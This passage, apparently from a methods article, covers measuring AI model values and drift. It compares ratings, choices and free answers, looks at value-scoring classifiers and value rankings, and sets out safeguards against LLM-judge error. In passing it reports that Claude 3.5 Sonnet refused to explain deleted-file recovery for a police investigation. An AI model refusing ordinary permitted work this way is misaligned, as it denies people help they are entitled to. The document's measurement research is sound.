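Human readers have the same problem. When language models judged a set of news summaries, the interaction variance was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance between systems. The ratio was 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. A reliable score can still be inaccurate. Going from one judge and ten summaries per system to nine judges and 50 summaries raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

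### Ratings, choices and free answers about the same situations

Free text may also give a different picture of a model's values than surveys and choices do, even when the situations are the same. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 model configurations, 20 chat models and 15 base models, on 5,144 situations from four existing collections. Each configuration rated possible responses one at a time, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". It then chose between pairs of responses, in both orders, and wrote a free answer without seeing any of the responses. The team turned each kind of result into a profile of ten basic values.

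In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. In the pairwise choices a different response won all eight comparisons, and the free answer recommended a divorce lawyer, a plan and gathering resources. The value rankings varied in a similar way across models:

| Comparison | Configurations | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 |
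| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.43 |

The first correlation compares ratings and choices of the same ready-made responses, so any mistake in assigning values to those responses affects both profiles alike. The other two involve free answers, which are new texts with new scoring errors. Some of the gap between 0.73 and 0.43 could therefore come from the scoring rather than from a difference in what the models favour. The correlation between ratings and free answers also ranged from −0.48 to 0.66 across individual models.

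A comparison that needs no value labels gave clearer results. Ratings predicted choices better than chance in all 17 configurations with enough data, and ten passed every check the team had set in advance. In those ten, a model typically chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Option order significantly affected choices in all 18 configurations that met the requirements for the test, with ten leaning towards the first option and eight towards the second.

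Chetvergov and colleagues also ran five scoring methods on the same free answers:

| Scoring method | Answers with at least one value | Answers with several values | Same top value as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, on extracted statements | 53.1% | 26.4% | 31% |
| DeBERTa, on extracted statements | 96.3% | 0.3% | 59% |
| DeBERTa, sentence by sentence | 97.1% | 1.1% | reference |
| DeBERTa, on the whole answer | 97.1% | 12.6% | 82% |
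| FULCRA | 97.1% | 95.7% | 32% |

DeBERTa and ValueLlama disagree partly because they measure different things. DeBERTa detects whether a text involves a value, while ValueLlama also estimates whether the text supports or opposes it. An attack on tradition would therefore count towards tradition with DeBERTa but against it with ValueLlama. The choice of model can reverse a conclusion. For example, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ranked first of the ten values when DeBERTa scored the extracted statements, and ninth when ValueLlama scored them.

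Human labels didn't fully settle the matter, because three annotations of each of 200 answers agreed only moderately on which values were present, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.415. FULCRA came closest to the annotators' majority view, but that comparison covered only 91 answers. ValueLlama found no value in almost half of the free-text answers, so no configuration had enough scored answers to meet the team's standard for claiming that its free text and ratings express the same values.

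### Whether free-text rankings predict anything else

A value ranking from free text is more credible if it predicts what a model does in another setting. A researcher writing on the Alignment Forum as Tim tested this with an existing dataset of 43,960 chat questions that each set two values against each other. An automated grader had scored how strongly every answer expressed each value. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to explain how to recover deleted files for a police investigation. The grader gave the refusal 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing", so a refusal can still count towards a value.

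Tim treated each question as a contest between its two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, with a correction for questions whose phrasing favours one value. The resulting rankings of 3,302 values predicted the outcome of new contests 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For OpenAI's o4-mini the figure was 62.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

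In a second test, an AI agent held longer conversations with four models whose rankings had predicted well, using 20 pairs of values. The models mostly favoured the value their ranking placed higher. This is encouraging, but Tim chose pairs with large predicted differences, and an automated grader scored these conversations too. If both graders misread a style in the same way, the two tests would agree for that reason alone.

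Refusals are easier to recognise than values, but the rankings did little to predict them. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, but overall the models refused them just as often. The one exception was Grok 4 on computer-generated questions, where the effect could be chance (*p* = 0.02). Such rankings therefore seem better suited to detecting a large change in a model's priorities than to predicting what it will refuse.

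### Keeping judge error out of the drift

The same version of the judge should score every checkpoint. A judge with downloadable weights is safest, because a provider can't change it halfway through the study. The judge's prompt must also stay fixed. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) introduced typos, line breaks and synonyms into the prompts of seven judges, and none stayed consistent on every criterion. More detailed instructions usually helped. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a dialogue sounds, they lowered the measure of inconsistency from 0.28 to 0.10, the highest value the team considers acceptable.

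If the judge has to change, researchers should rescore the old replies with the new judge, which requires having saved their full text. Even with a fixed judge, it is worth including a few hundred old replies in every new batch. Because those replies are the same each time, any shift in their average score must come from the judging. The software should not reuse stored verdicts during this check. Anand found that a service had returned saved copies for 99.8 per cent of repeated requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

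The judge should not be shown which checkpoint wrote a reply. *BiasScope* (2026) describes judges that rate identical content differently when it is labeled with a well-known model's name. Removing names and checkpoint numbers prevents this, and shuffling the replies from all checkpoints together keeps a change in the judging service from affecting only one checkpoint. The model under test should not judge its own replies. In all 17 configurations that Chetvergov and colleagues could test properly, models preferred their own earlier answer to the ready-made alternatives.

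Using judges from several companies helps more than using several from one. After adjusting for how each judge uses the scale, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. A drift that appears with every judge is more convincing than one that appears only in their average. Researchers can also test for style bias by rewriting some old replies to be longer or more hedged without changing their stance. If the scores change, a similar change in style during training could have produced the measured drift.

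Human labels can correct the remaining errors if they are collected for each checkpoint. In the worked example, the judge recognised 94.4 per cent of the replies that took a side at the earlier checkpoint and 85.4 per cent at the later one. Dividing each measured share by the recognition rate for that checkpoint gives the correct 80 per cent both times. Dividing both by the average rate gives 84 and 76 per cent, a false drift of 8 points, which is slightly worse than no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this risk whenever researchers compare models. Error rates may also differ between topics, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a correction that allows separate estimates for different kinds of output.

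The correction adds its own noise because the error rates are estimates. With 200 human-labelled replies per checkpoint, all of which take a side, the corrected drift in the example would have a margin of error of about 5 points even if the judge had scored an unlimited number of replies.
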